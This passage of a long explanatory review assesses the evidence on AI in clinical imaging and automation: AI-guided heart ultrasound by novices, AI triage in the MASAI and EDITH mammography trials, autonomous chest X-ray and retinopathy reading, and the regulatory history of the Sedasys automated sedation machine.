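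A test before starting may be more useful than a fixed number of training hours. *Nurse-led home-based detection of cardiac dysfunction by ultrasound* reports that nurses in Tunisia had to produce three examinations of sufficient quality in a row before they could scan patients at home. The hernia trial in Sierra Leone had a similar test.

### Results outside large hospitals

The strongest reason for AI guidance is that it could bring scans to places without sonographers, but results in those places have been weaker. Wright and colleagues tested Caption Health's software in two rural towns and four remote communities in Australia. Six nurses, two doctors and two Aboriginal health workers, none of whom had done a heart scan before, examined 181 patients. They had online lessons, a day of hands-on training and video feedback on request. The images from beside the breastbone were good enough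 in 72% of patients, and those from the tip of the heart in 55%. Only 81 patients, or 45%, had adequate images from both positions.

These figures are far lower than the 98.8% in the American hospitals, partly because the two studies measured different things. Narang's cardiologists judged whether the whole examination could answer a broad question, and one or two good clips may be enough for that. Wright's team scored the individual views. When the cardiologists scored individual views in the American study, they found that two standard views from the tip of the heart were both good in 70.4% of the nurses' examinations. Some of the gap remains, perhaps because, as Wright and colleagues suggest, rural staff had less contact with people who scan hearts every day. They conclude that the method is better suited to occasional use when no sonographer is available than to routinely replacing sonographers.

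In the main analysis, doctors and more practised operators obtained complete scans more often. But doctors did 110 of the 181 scans, and both associations disappeared when the researchers allowed for the same few people doing many scans each. With ten operators, the effects of profession, practice and individual talent are nearly impossible to separate.

The Ugandan trial shows that whether a novice's scan is good enough can depend heavily on the condition being assessed. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Guidance for Rheumatic Heart Disease Screening by Novices* (Peck, Rwebembera and colleagues, 2023) describes 36 novices in Kampala who scanned 50 volunteers after one day of training. Half the volunteers had rheumatic heart disease, which is heart valve damage caused by an earlier infection. Cardiologists could decide whether the disease was present from more than 90% of the novices' scans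 and 99% of the experts'. The novices' scans were adequate for assessing a leaking aortic valve 79% of the time and a narrowed one 50% of the time, compared with 99% and 91% for the experts' scans.

Shittu and Quaye attribute the drop to Doppler, the ultrasound method that shows blood flow, because the operator has to line up the beam with the flow. The novices also struggled with one of the views used for the aortic valve, which reached a passing score in only 38% of their scans. A programme that screens mainly for rheumatic damage to the mitral valve could reasonably use such operators, but it could not tell people that their aortic valves were healthy.

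### What "diagnostic quality" measures

In most of these studies, "diagnostic quality" is an expert's opinion of an image. Reviewers usually score each clip from 1 to 5 on the American College of Emergency Physicians scale, and 3 or higher is a pass. In the study by Trost and colleagues, a clip passed if at least three of five cardiologists gave it a passing score. A second reader in the Australian study agreed only moderately with the first.

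An ultrasound image can be judged good enough to check for a disease without evidence that it would reveal the disease. In the trial by Narang and colleagues, nearly 99% of the nurses' examinations were good enough to check for fluid around the heart, which can stop the heart from filling. But only 8 of the 244 enrolled patients had a significant amount, so a reader who answered "no significant fluid" every time would have been right for 97% of them. Eight patients are too few to show how often a nurse's scan would miss the fluid. The trial is more informative about the left ventricle, because its size or function was abnormal in 177 of the patients.

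Even when most scans succeed, they may fail more often in patients who are harder to scan. The American nurses' scans showed the right ventricle well enough to judge its size in every patient of normal weight or below, but in only 84.8% of patients with obesity. In Australia, larger patients were less likely to have a complete scan. Trost and colleagues found no effect of obesity on their four main questions, but their study included only 50 patients with obesity and nobody from emergency departments or intensive care.

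Huh and Park found that few studies reported outcomes that matter to patients, and they warn against treating better images as evidence of better health. One trial came closer to measuring these outcomes by giving AI-assisted bedside heart scans to hospital doctors who were not heart specialists. According to *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, the doctors changed treatment plans more often with AI, but it is unknown whether the changes were right. Wright's study is part of a larger randomised trial, AGILE-Echo, which tests whether AI-guided scans are useful for finding heart disease in rural and remote Australia, a question more relevant to health services than image quality.

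### Who interprets the images

The trials by Narang, Trost and Baloescu changed who held the probe, but experts still judged the images. Whether this changes the specialist's job depends on who would otherwise do the scan, which differed between Trost's two hospitals. In Bordeaux, cardiologists did the expert scans, so a guided nurse could free them from the manual work. In New York, sonographers did the expert scans, so a guided nurse would take over the sonographer's work and the cardiologist would go on reading images as before.

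Reading scans afterwards is safe enough for most scans, but only if the reader can still get a missing view. If a cardiologist finds the next day that there is no usable picture of a valve, the patient has to come back, which may mean a long journey from a remote community. A cardiologist reading from a distance also depends on what the operator chose to record. A good sonographer who notices something odd will look at it from another angle, but a novice working through a fixed list of views may not notice it. There will also be many more scans to read if many more people can take them.

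In *Point-of-care AI-enhanced novice echocardiography for screening heart failure (PANES-HF)*, Huang, Koh and colleagues (2024) also used AI instead of a cardiologist to read the images. The only operator was a study coordinator who had spent two weeks with sonographers at the National Heart Centre Singapore, although Shittu and Quaye call this a nurse-led clinic. The coordinator scanned 100 patients with known or suspected heart failure, guided by one AI program. A second program then estimated the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. A figure below 50% counted as reduced.

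The software could produce an estimate for 96 patients. Judged against a standard scan read by a cardiologist, it detected 22 of the 26 patients with reduced function (84.6%) and correctly cleared 64 of the other 70 (91.4%). This could help decide who should get a full scan first, but missing four of 26 patients is a lot if nobody looks again. Because there was only one operator, we also can't tell how well others would do.

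In a larger study reported in *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, software analysed handheld scans of 587 patients with suspected heart failure, including poor images. It detected only 61% of the patients with seriously reduced pumping, but when it found no serious reduction, it was right 97% of the time. The 97% figure can mislead because most of the patients did not have the problem, so the software could miss many cases and still usually be right when it found none. A trial of image quality doesn't show whether software can read scans accurately without a specialist check, so that use needs separate evidence.

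### What the FDA authorised in 2020

In February 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorised Caption Guidance on the basis of the nurse trial. According to the agency's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Caption Guidance*, the intended users are "medical professionals", including sonographers and people with no special training in heart ultrasound. The software is authorised to help them take ten standard views in adults, and it is available only on a physician's order.

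The FDA required the labelling to describe the intended users and their recommended training, and to warn that only qualified medical professionals may interpret the images. It saw the product as a way for people who are not heart sonographers to take images that an expert could review later. The main risks it identified were unnecessary further examinations and delayed diagnosis caused by poor images. The trial's only adverse event, pain where the probe had become warm, was unrelated to the guidance.

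Caption Health also has a separate program that estimates ejection fraction and gives a margin of error. A clinician can edit each estimate and must accept or reject it, according to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software*. A licensed physician must operate the program or supervise whoever does. The FDA thus let a wide range of people take the images but put tighter limits on who could interpret them.

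The evidence behind "medical professionals" is stronger for nurses than for the other users. The nurses had five to six hours of teaching and practice over two days, and then scanned 240 patients. Certified medical assistants, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and hospital doctors took part only in a usability test, after an hour and a half of training. They scanned a volunteer, and passed if the software automatically recorded at least one of the ten views. On average it recorded 76% of the views, with no significant difference between the professions. This is encouraging for medical assistants, but the nurses had to show much more, because nobody in the usability test had to find a sick patient's heart.

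## Can AI read a scan with no specialist checking it?

In most of the ultrasound trials, an expert still read the images that a novice had taken. In other fields, health services have begun to reduce how much specialists read. In Swedish breast screening, software decides whether a mammogram (a breast X-ray) needs one radiologist or two. A system certified in Europe reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist and passes the rest to one. An American system for diabetic eye disease produces every result itself, in clinics that have no eye specialist. Evidence for one of these arrangements is of little use in judging the other two, because each removes a different amount of the specialist's work.

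### One radiologist instead of two

Some European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently. This doubles the work, although the vast majority of the women have nothing wrong (Yao and Chae, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*).

The Swedish trial MASAI tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 105,934 women, randomly assigned to two groups at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists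 could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the program also marked suspicious areas on the image. The software both sorted the mammograms and helped radiologists read them, so the trial cannot separate the two effects.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
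| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Slightly more women were recalled, but that difference could easily be chance.

Finding more cancers is good only if those cancers would have caused harm. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that a woman would never have noticed them. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment she didn't need. The risk is greatest for in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. These made up 23 of the 76 extra cancers, and Hernström and colleagues report that about half were high-grade, the more worrying kind. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit, since most were small invasive cancers that had not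 reached the lymph nodes.

A better test is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI, narrowly within the trial's non-inferiority margin of 20% more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announces "fewer missed cancer cases". That is true of the women in the trial, but the difference of 11 cancers could be due to chance, so it is too strong a claim about the method.

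Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The gain is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening, so overdiagnosis would inflate it. With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed within the next two years. This suggests that most of the extra cancers would otherwise have been found more than two years later, or never. Only longer follow-up can show how many belong to each group.

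### What the remaining radiologist does

Gommers suggests AI could ease the pressure on radiologists and free them for other clinical tasks, according to AJMC (2026). But a radiologist still read every mammogram in the AI group of the MASAI trial.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* looked back at mammograms from women whose outcomes were known, and its results give an estimate of how much that reader matters. Transpara 1.7, the version used in MASAI, gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. Under the Swedish rule, a single radiologist would have read the mammograms with the other cancers, about 13% of the total. If nobody had read those mammograms, screening would have missed these cancers.

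A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the screen-detected cancers, so the same sorting rule might now be safer. But it gave the top score to 44.5% of the interval cancers, no better than the old version's 45.0%.

Yao and Chae describe a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations, which used a three-dimensional form of mammography. If AI had read every examination first and radiologists had read only the high-risk ones, human reading would have fallen by about 70%, and 2.7% of the cancers found at screening would have been missed. In a programme where two people read every examination, a 70% cut means that at least two in five examinations have no human reader. AI would be reading those examinations autonomously, which MASAI did not test.

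### The British trial

The United Kingdom is now testing AI on a much larger scale in a trial called EDITH. Recruitment began in Cambridge in November 2026, at the first of about 30 planned sites, according to *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) in The New Statesman, a Ghanaian newspaper that relays BBC reporting.

The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women and sets out three ways of reading their mammograms:

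- Two human experts read each mammogram, as now.
- One expert reads it, and AI then looks for anything that expert missed. The AI replaces the second reader.
- AI reads first. If it rates cancer as unlikely, one expert reads the mammogram; if likely, two do. A very high score sends the case straight to arbitration, in which a further expert or a panel decides.

The researchers randomise whole clinic days, so all the women who attend on a given day have their mammograms read the same way. Each centre receives one approved AI tool, chosen at random, and The New Statesman reports that four companies are taking part. Using several tools should help show whether the benefit depends on the product, which MASAI could not show because it tested a single program. If the AI cannot read a mammogram, for example because the woman has implants, two people read it as usual. The researchers still count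 her in the AI group, so the results will reflect how the service would run in practice.

To count as a worthwhile improvement, an AI arrangement must find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women and lead to no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. The country screens about 2.1 million women a year, so that limit would allow about 4,200 extra recalls a year. According to the ISRCTN registry, the researchers settled on the figure with representatives of patients and the public.

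The main analysis will come before the interval cancers are known. Women in the UK also wait three years between screenings, longer than in MASAI, so a missed cancer has more time to grow. Even if the early results on cancer detection are good, the most important safety question will therefore stay open for several more years. Zhang (2026), in Xinhua's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, reports that the National Health Service (NHS) will change its practice only if the evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as the current method.

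Even in the EDITH trial's most ambitious outcome, one expert would still read each mammogram. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *Real potential but not a quick fix*, but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### Clearing normal chest X-rays with no radiologist

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, analyses chest X-rays and issues reports that no radiologist has checked for those it classifies as normal with high confidence. Every other X-ray goes to a radiologist. In 2022 ChestLink received a CE mark, which certifies that a product meets European Union law. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* calls it the first approved imaging product to make diagnoses autonomously.

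The system can be safe without being especially good at diagnosis, because its makers can set the confidence threshold for clearing an X-ray very high. It then misses few abnormalities, though it also clears few X-rays. *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of the system on 9,579 past X-rays from primary care patients in Oulu, Finland. The system cleared 1,701 of them, and the researchers judged nine of those to be real misses. Four showed a slightly enlarged heart, four a slight clouding of the lung and one a little fluid around the lung. None was an emergency. Sensitivity was 99.8%, and the system would have spared radiologists 17.7% of the X-rays.

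The figure of nine misses depends heavily on what counts as normal. The original radiologist had mentioned something abnormal in 156 of the cleared X-rays, or about 9%. Two radiologists on the research team reviewed these and decided that 147 of the findings did not matter. Many were things like healed rib fractures, so this was probably reasonable. But the team also treated findings visible only in side views as insignificant, because the software could not yet analyse those views. One of the researchers worked for Oxipit. Nobody rechecked the images that both the software and the original radiologist had called normal, so the results would not include any disease that both had missed.

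AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a larger British study with a similar pattern. ChestLink cleared 9,821 of 82,761 X-rays from hospital wards and outpatient clinics, about one in eight. The article reports that clinicians had noted abnormalities in 426 of the cleared X-rays (4.3%), and that the researchers considered 15 of these clinically significant (0.15% of those cleared). Either percentage could fairly be given as the system's error rate, depending on whether it counts every missed abnormality or only the clinically significant ones.

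In a Danish study of 1,529 patients, ChestLink flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, nearly 27 percentage points more than the radiologists' reports did, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. This doesn't make it the better reader, because a program can catch more disease by flagging more X-rays for radiologists to check, and ChestLink also flagged most of the normal ones. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* covers the same study, in which at most 28% of the normal X-rays could have been taken off the radiologists' list.

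Results for one product also don't apply to another, even from the same company. Oxipit's ChestEye, a separate program, lists findings for a radiologist to consider. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities*, it labelled 93 of 263 abnormal X-rays as free of findings. That many misses may be tolerable when a radiologist also reads the scans, but would be dangerous if the program worked alone.

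### ChestLink in real use

The Finnish, Danish and British studies compared ChestLink with reports that doctors had already written, so no patient was sent home because of its answer. As for its use in practice, the company said that pilots had processed more than 500,000 X-rays with 99% sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors, according to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*. That is hard to reconcile with the British figure of 15 errors in 9,821, unless ChestLink cleared very few X-rays in the pilots or errors were counted differently.

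A different program has been identifying normal chest X-rays of patients referred by family doctors in two English NHS trusts, since 2022 in one and 2023 in the other. Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues estimate in *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023) that the program could remove a fifth of all chest X-rays from the workload. Despite the word "Autonomously" in the title, the trusts used the program as decision support, so people were still responsible for the reports.

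Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that British radiation rules require a human to sign off each report, which makes autonomous reporting illegal in the UK. They would like the rules to change once professionals have agreed on what "normal" means and how safe a system must be. They also point out that hospitals usually discover reading errors when a second radiologist disagrees with the first, a check that disappears when no radiologist reads the image. To monitor errors, they suggest having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared X-rays.

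The sample would have to be big. At the British rate of 15 significant misses in 9,821, a radiologist who checked 1,000 cleared X-rays would expect to find one or two. If the software missed twice as many, the radiologist would expect to find about three, and nobody could tell that increase from chance.

### A result in a clinic with no eye specialist

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, goes furthest in reading scans without a specialist. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness but often produces no symptoms until late. People with diabetes need regular eye examinations, and many don't get them.

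An assistant in an ordinary clinic photographs both retinas with a special camera, and software interprets the photographs without a doctor. The software first checks the quality of the photographs and prompts the assistant to retake them if they are poor. It then reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient should be tested again in a year.

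Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested AI diagnosis without a specialist's check at ten American primary care sites in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. The operators needed only a high school education, had never photographed an eye for medical purposes, and received four hours of training. For comparison, a specialist reading centre judged the same patients' eyes from more detailed images taken by experienced photographers.

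The software gave a result for 819 of the 852 patients with a usable reference result, and could not grade the other 33 (3.9%). It detected 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After the researchers corrected for how they had recruited patients, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. IDx, which made the software and was founded by Abràmoff, paid for the trial.

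The case for using IDx-DR without a specialist is arguably stronger than the case for ChestLink, even though its sensitivity is only 87%, far below ChestLink's 99%. The 25 patients it missed were due another test in a year, and retinopathy usually worsens slowly. Many patients would otherwise have had no examination at all, and a somewhat less accurate test can find more disease if many more people take it. The randomised ACCESS trial by Wolf and colleagues (2024) offered young people with diabetes either an AI examination during a clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had been examined, compared with 22% of the referral group.

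The four hours of training were enough because the operator only had to aim a camera. The software checked the photograph immediately, so the operator could retake an unusable picture or refer the patient. In the novice's heart scan in the previous section, by contrast, a missing view might not be noticed until the next day.

People can still think the system has checked more than it has. It doesn't check for glaucoma or eye tumours, which an eye specialist might notice during a full examination. When the FDA authorised the system in 2018, it said patients would still need complete eye examinations at certain ages. It also said people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters should see an eye specialist instead of using the system.

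### Why screening is easier than diagnosing the sick

The FDA's exclusion of people with symptoms reflects a general difference between screening healthy people and diagnosing ill ones. Screening checks for one disease, chosen in advance, in people who mostly don't have it. Fewer than 1% of British mammograms show cancer. Staff take the images in a standard way, and the next step is standard too, with further tests after a positive result and another screening after a set time if the result is negative. Developers can train and test software for this specific job.

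When a patient is ill, doctors have to find out what is wrong, and a normal scan may not settle that. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal. Software could correctly report the X-ray as normal and still contribute to a missed cancer, if a busy doctor relied on the report and ordered no more tests. A radiologist who had read the referral might have recommended the CT scan. What counts as normal also varies with the patient. After an operation, for instance, the radiologist has to separate the expected changes from those that need urgent treatment.

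The danger of a missed finding also depends on how soon the patient needs treatment. If screening misses an early cancer or mild retinopathy, the next round may catch it, though that may be too late for a fast-growing cancer. A patient with a collapsed lung cannot wait that long.

ChestLink falls between the two. It answers a narrow question, but the people it clears usually had an X-ray because of symptoms. Its reports of normal X-rays would be safer if the doctor who ordered the X-ray could easily ask for a radiologist's opinion, as Nash and colleagues propose.

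One disadvantage of removing specialists from screening is that disease is rare among the people screened, so a program can perform badly for a long time before anyone notices. A small increase in false alarms also affects thousands of healthy people.

### The New York proposal and American law

In 2026 the head of New York City's public hospitals said AI could replace many radiologists if the rules changed. Radiologists objected. For mammography, the rule preventing this is federal, so neither the city nor its hospitals can waive it.

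The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. FDA regulations require the physician to have a medical licence, either board certification or at least three months of formal training in mammography, and 60 hours of teaching. The physician must also have read 240 mammograms under supervision before starting, and must then read at least 960 every two years. A hospital could lawfully use AI to read the images in addition to the physician, but not as a replacement. The requirement for a physician is in the Act itself, so Congress would have to decide to remove it.

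MASAI is weak support for changing that law. American hospitals normally have only one radiologist read a mammogram, so taking one away would leave none, whereas Sweden normally has two and would still have one. The Norwegian study is closer to the proposal, and its results are not alarming. If screening finds 5 cancers per 1,000 women, as it did in MASAI's control group, missing 2.7% of them, as in the Norwegian study, would mean about 14 missed cancers per 100,000 women screened. Ordinary reading by two radiologists in MASAI left 176 interval cancers per 100,000. But the 2.7% was calculated from old examinations, and an actual programme could do worse.

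New York could find out more without changing any law. AI could read each mammogram and record its answer, and a radiologist could then read it as usual without seeing that answer. After enough women had been screened, the hospitals would know which cancers only the radiologists had found and which only the AI had found. This would cost money and save radiologists no time at first, but it would provide much better evidence than either side has now.

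### What is authorised as of December 2026

| Use of AI | Legal position | Who still reads the image |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting mammograms for one or two readers, Sweden | In use in many regions | At least one radiologist |
| Replacing a second mammogram reader, UK | Under trial | At least one human expert |
| Reading mammograms alone, United States | Federal law requires a physician | A qualified physician |
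| Clearing normal chest X-rays alone, European Union | ChestLink certified since 2022 | Nobody, for the X-rays it clears |
| Clearing normal chest X-rays alone, UK | Prohibited | A human, who signs the report |
| Detecting diabetic retinopathy, United States | IDx-DR authorised since 2018, and rivals since | Nobody, unless the patient is referred |

A CE mark allows a company to sell a product for a stated use, but it does not determine who must sign a medical report. ChestLink can therefore hold a European certificate for autonomous reporting while British law forbids hospitals to use it that way. Public opinion in Britain may also slow any change. Nash and colleagues cite a Royal College of Radiologists survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported letting it work autonomously.

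## Why did an automated sedation machine still need an anaesthetist nearby?

Sedasys, a machine developed by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon Endo-Surgery, was an attempt to sedate patients during endoscopy without an anaesthetist. Automating sedation is more dangerous than automating the reading of chest X-rays, because a sedated patient who stops breathing needs help within minutes, while there are usually hours or days in which someone might catch a misread X-ray. The FDA approved Sedasys in 2013 on condition that someone trained in general anaesthesia was on site. Ethicon stopped selling it in 2016, before anyone had found out whether the condition was necessary.

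### A drug that nurses could not normally give

The Health Care Blog notes that propofol works within moments and wears off quickly, which suits a short examination. But too much of it causes general anaesthesia, and it has no antidote. Doctors can use other drugs to reverse the older combination for endoscopy, midazolam with an opioid such as fentanyl.

Under propofol's American label, only people trained in general anaesthesia may give it. According to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), which explains why the agency approved the machine, endoscopy units therefore had two main options. A nurse could give the older drugs under the gastroenterologist's direction, or an anaesthetist or nurse anaesthetist could give propofol. Sedasys was a third option that let the nurse and gastroenterologist give propofol themselves.

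### What the machine controlled

The team entered a dose rate. Sedasys worked out a starting dose from that rate and the patient's weight, delivered it over three minutes, and then continued at the entered rate. The first continuous rate could not exceed 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the team had to wait three minutes between increases.

Meanwhile the machine tracked the patient's blood oxygen, heart rate, blood pressure and breathing, including the carbon dioxide in each breath. To test whether the patient was still responsive, it used a sound and a vibrating handset to prompt them to press a button, and it limited dose increases according to the response. If a patient could not hear the prompt or work the button, the team could check responsiveness instead.

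| What the machine detected | What it did |
|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation below 96% | Raised the oxygen flow from 2 to 8 litres a minute |
| Oxygen saturation down to 92%, or breathing slowing (yellow alarm) | Paused the propofol, then restarted it at a lower rate once the patient recovered |
| Oxygen saturation of 88% or less | Raised the oxygen flow to 12 litres a minute |
| Oxygen saturation of 85% or less, or breathing stopped (red alarm) | Stopped the propofol until a clinician restarted it |
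| Abnormal heart rate or blood pressure (red alarm) | Sounded the alarm but left the dose alone |

The designers thought a rule would not be enough to handle low blood pressure (last row). It can be a reflex reaction to the procedure, and cutting the sedative may then be the wrong response, so a doctor had to work out the cause.

Engineers wrote all these rules in advance. Unlike the image-reading programs in the previous section, Sedasys used feedback control rather than machine learning. It could lower the dose on its own, without a human checking first, but only a person could raise it. For that reason DocMode, a medical education site, says it was not a closed-loop system.

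Staff also had a button for an extra dose, which went in within 10 to 30 seconds. The machine blocked an extra dose only during the 90 seconds after the previous one. If the patient had stopped breathing, it warned the clinician but would still deliver the drug. In the main trial, clinicians used the button in 267 of 347 colonoscopies, and these extra doses made up 27% of all the propofol given. The safety of these manual doses depended on the judgement of the person pressing the button.

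### Testing with less and less help from anaesthetists

Ethicon reduced the anaesthetist's role in stages. After small tests of prototypes and doses, it ran two feasibility studies, in the United States and Belgium, with 96 patients in total. In the first stage, an anaesthetist operated the machine for 48 patients. In the second, the endoscopist and nurse operated it for the other 48 while an anaesthetist stayed in the room. The main trial then took place without an anaesthetist.

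Patients had slightly more trouble with low oxygen in the second stage than in the first, but the difference could easily be due to chance. One of the 96 did not respond to a painful squeeze of the shoulder muscle for two minutes, which means the sedation was much deeper than intended. The FDA considered the two studies enough evidence of safety for the next trial to run with no anaesthetist present. That seems reasonable for a closely watched trial, but the studies would have been a poor basis for ordinary use, because a team that needed rescuing once in 200 cases would probably not have needed it in 48.

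### The trial of 1,000 patients

Between March and October 2007, researchers at eight American sites randomly assigned 1,000 adults to receive either propofol through Sedasys or midazolam and an opioid given by hand. In both groups, a nurse with no training in general anaesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction. About seven in ten patients were having a colonoscopy, and the rest an upper endoscopy, which examines the gullet and stomach. The trial excluded emergencies and people with diagnosed sleep apnoea or severe obesity, who are more likely to have breathing trouble under sedation.

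The main outcome was a score that combined how often, how far and for how long a patient's oxygen saturation fell below 90%. Roughly speaking, 20 seconds at 85% would add 100 points. These were the results for colonoscopy:

| | Sedasys | Older drugs, given by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 358 | 363 |
| Average low-oxygen score | 17.8 | 98.8 |
| Patients with a low-oxygen episode | 18 (5%) | 56 (15%) |
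| Patients who stopped breathing for over 30 seconds | 127 (35%) | 119 (33%) |
| Average recovery time | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Doctors' satisfaction, out of 100 | 92.4 | 75.8 |

In upper endoscopy, the low-oxygen score was also better with Sedasys (38.6 against 60.2), but the difference was not statistically significant. No Sedasys patient died or was admitted to hospital. One patient in the other group needed a bag and mask to help them breathe.

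Sedasys did less well on depth of sedation. Twelve of its 496 patients (2.4%) were at some point more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 5 of the 504 others (1.0%). Five Sedasys patients briefly reached general anaesthesia, compared with one in the other group. These numbers are small enough that the differences could be due to chance. Johnson & Johnson nevertheless claimed in *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013) that the machine "reduces risks associated with oversedation". The company could point to the oxygen results, but oversedation itself was more common with its machine.

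Sedasys's advantage in the oxygen results may have come largely from the extra oxygen it supplied and not from better control of the sedative. It turned up the oxygen as soon as a patient's saturation fell below 96%, while the trial required only a constant 2 litres a minute for everyone else. Extra oxygen keeps the blood's oxygen level up for a while even when someone is breathing badly, and about as many patients stopped breathing in one group as in the other. The extra oxygen would still be a real benefit to patients, but it would not show that the machine had made propofol safe for use by people who could not manage an airway.

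Results also varied greatly between sites. Two of the eight sites treated about a fifth of the colonoscopy patients in the comparison group but accounted for about four fifths of that group's low-oxygen total. At one of these two, patients did worse with Sedasys than patients at any of the other six sites did without it. Sedasys still did better than the comparison group when the FDA's reviewers excluded both sites. But the variation suggests some units could have improved safety considerably by changing how they gave the old drugs.

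### Compared with whom?

The trial compared the machine, which gave propofol, with a nurse giving different drugs, rather than with an anaesthetist giving propofol. Because both the drug and the way of giving it differed, the trial cannot separate their effects. For instance, one would expect faster recovery with propofol however it was given.

The choice of comparison group became one of two main disputes between Ethicon and the FDA. According to The Hospitalist's *FDA Review of Propofol Administration Device in Limbo*, the agency wrote that it could not judge the distinct risks of using the machine without a group receiving propofol from trained clinicians. FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011), a notice of the planned appeal hearing, records Ethicon's reply that it had chosen to compare Sedasys with the standard care it would replace.

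Both sides had a point, because the right comparison depends on what patients would otherwise get. The trial made the relevant comparison for units where nurses give midazolam, and the machine did well. It did not measure what patients would lose if a unit that already has an anaesthetist in the room stopped using one. Ethicon had earlier compared sedation by gastroenterology teams and by anaesthetists in a 300-patient study of existing practice, which did not test the machine.

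The other dispute was about the deep sedation. The FDA's device centre called it a "serious safety signal" and wanted to restrict the machine to people trained in general anaesthesia, which would have removed the reason for buying it. Ethicon answered that none of the five patients who reached general anaesthesia had stopped breathing or run short of oxygen. But five cases are weak evidence that later patients would be safe too. Someone at the bedside still had to be able to rescue the patient, and Ethicon had not tested whether its proposed training would teach them how.

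### From refusal to conditional approval

The FDA's outside advisers had been more favourable, voting 8 to 2 in May 2009 that Sedasys was approvable with conditions. All ten wanted one person to do nothing but monitor the patient and manage the airway. Nine wanted users to have training in advanced airway management, and nine wanted a study after approval. They were also concerned about oversedation, the small number of sites, and the use of oxygen levels as a stand-in for harm.

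In February 2010 the FDA nevertheless told Ethicon that it could not approve the machine as proposed. Regulators in Europe and Canada approved it three months later. The FDA issued a formal denial in October, and in November it agreed to have a new panel review the decision. FDAnews' *Hamburg Agrees to Hear Appeal of Rejection of Ethicon Device* reports that Ethicon's appeal was only the second in 20 years that a company had made directly to the agency's commissioner. The new panel never met because Ethicon withdrew its appeal about two weeks before the hearing scheduled for December 2011, according to the FDA's cancellation notice.

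The two sides then found a compromise. An international society of anaesthetic pharmacologists developed a training course of online teaching followed by five simulated emergencies. Users had to learn how propofol works, which patients are at high risk, how to recognise sedation that is getting too deep, and how to deal with a blocked airway or weak breathing. The FDA approved Sedasys on 3 May 2013 for fairly healthy adults having a colonoscopy or upper endoscopy, and required users to complete this training.

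Under its power to restrict a device's use, the FDA also required someone trained in general anaesthesia to be on site and immediately available to respond to an emergency. A nurse anaesthetist would presumably have qualified, since the FDA's summary lists both anaesthetists and nurse anaesthetists as providers of propofol. The FDA added this second requirement because nobody yet knew whether a short course could replace the hands-on experience that both professions get. It was a precaution while Ethicon collected the missing evidence.

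The approval thus required a specialist in the building but not in the room. It also kept the panel's rule that the person managing sedation must have no other job during the procedure. A nurse managing ordinary moderate sedation may do other brief tasks, so some units may have needed an extra member of staff to use a machine meant to save labour.

### Two studies that could have removed the anaesthetist

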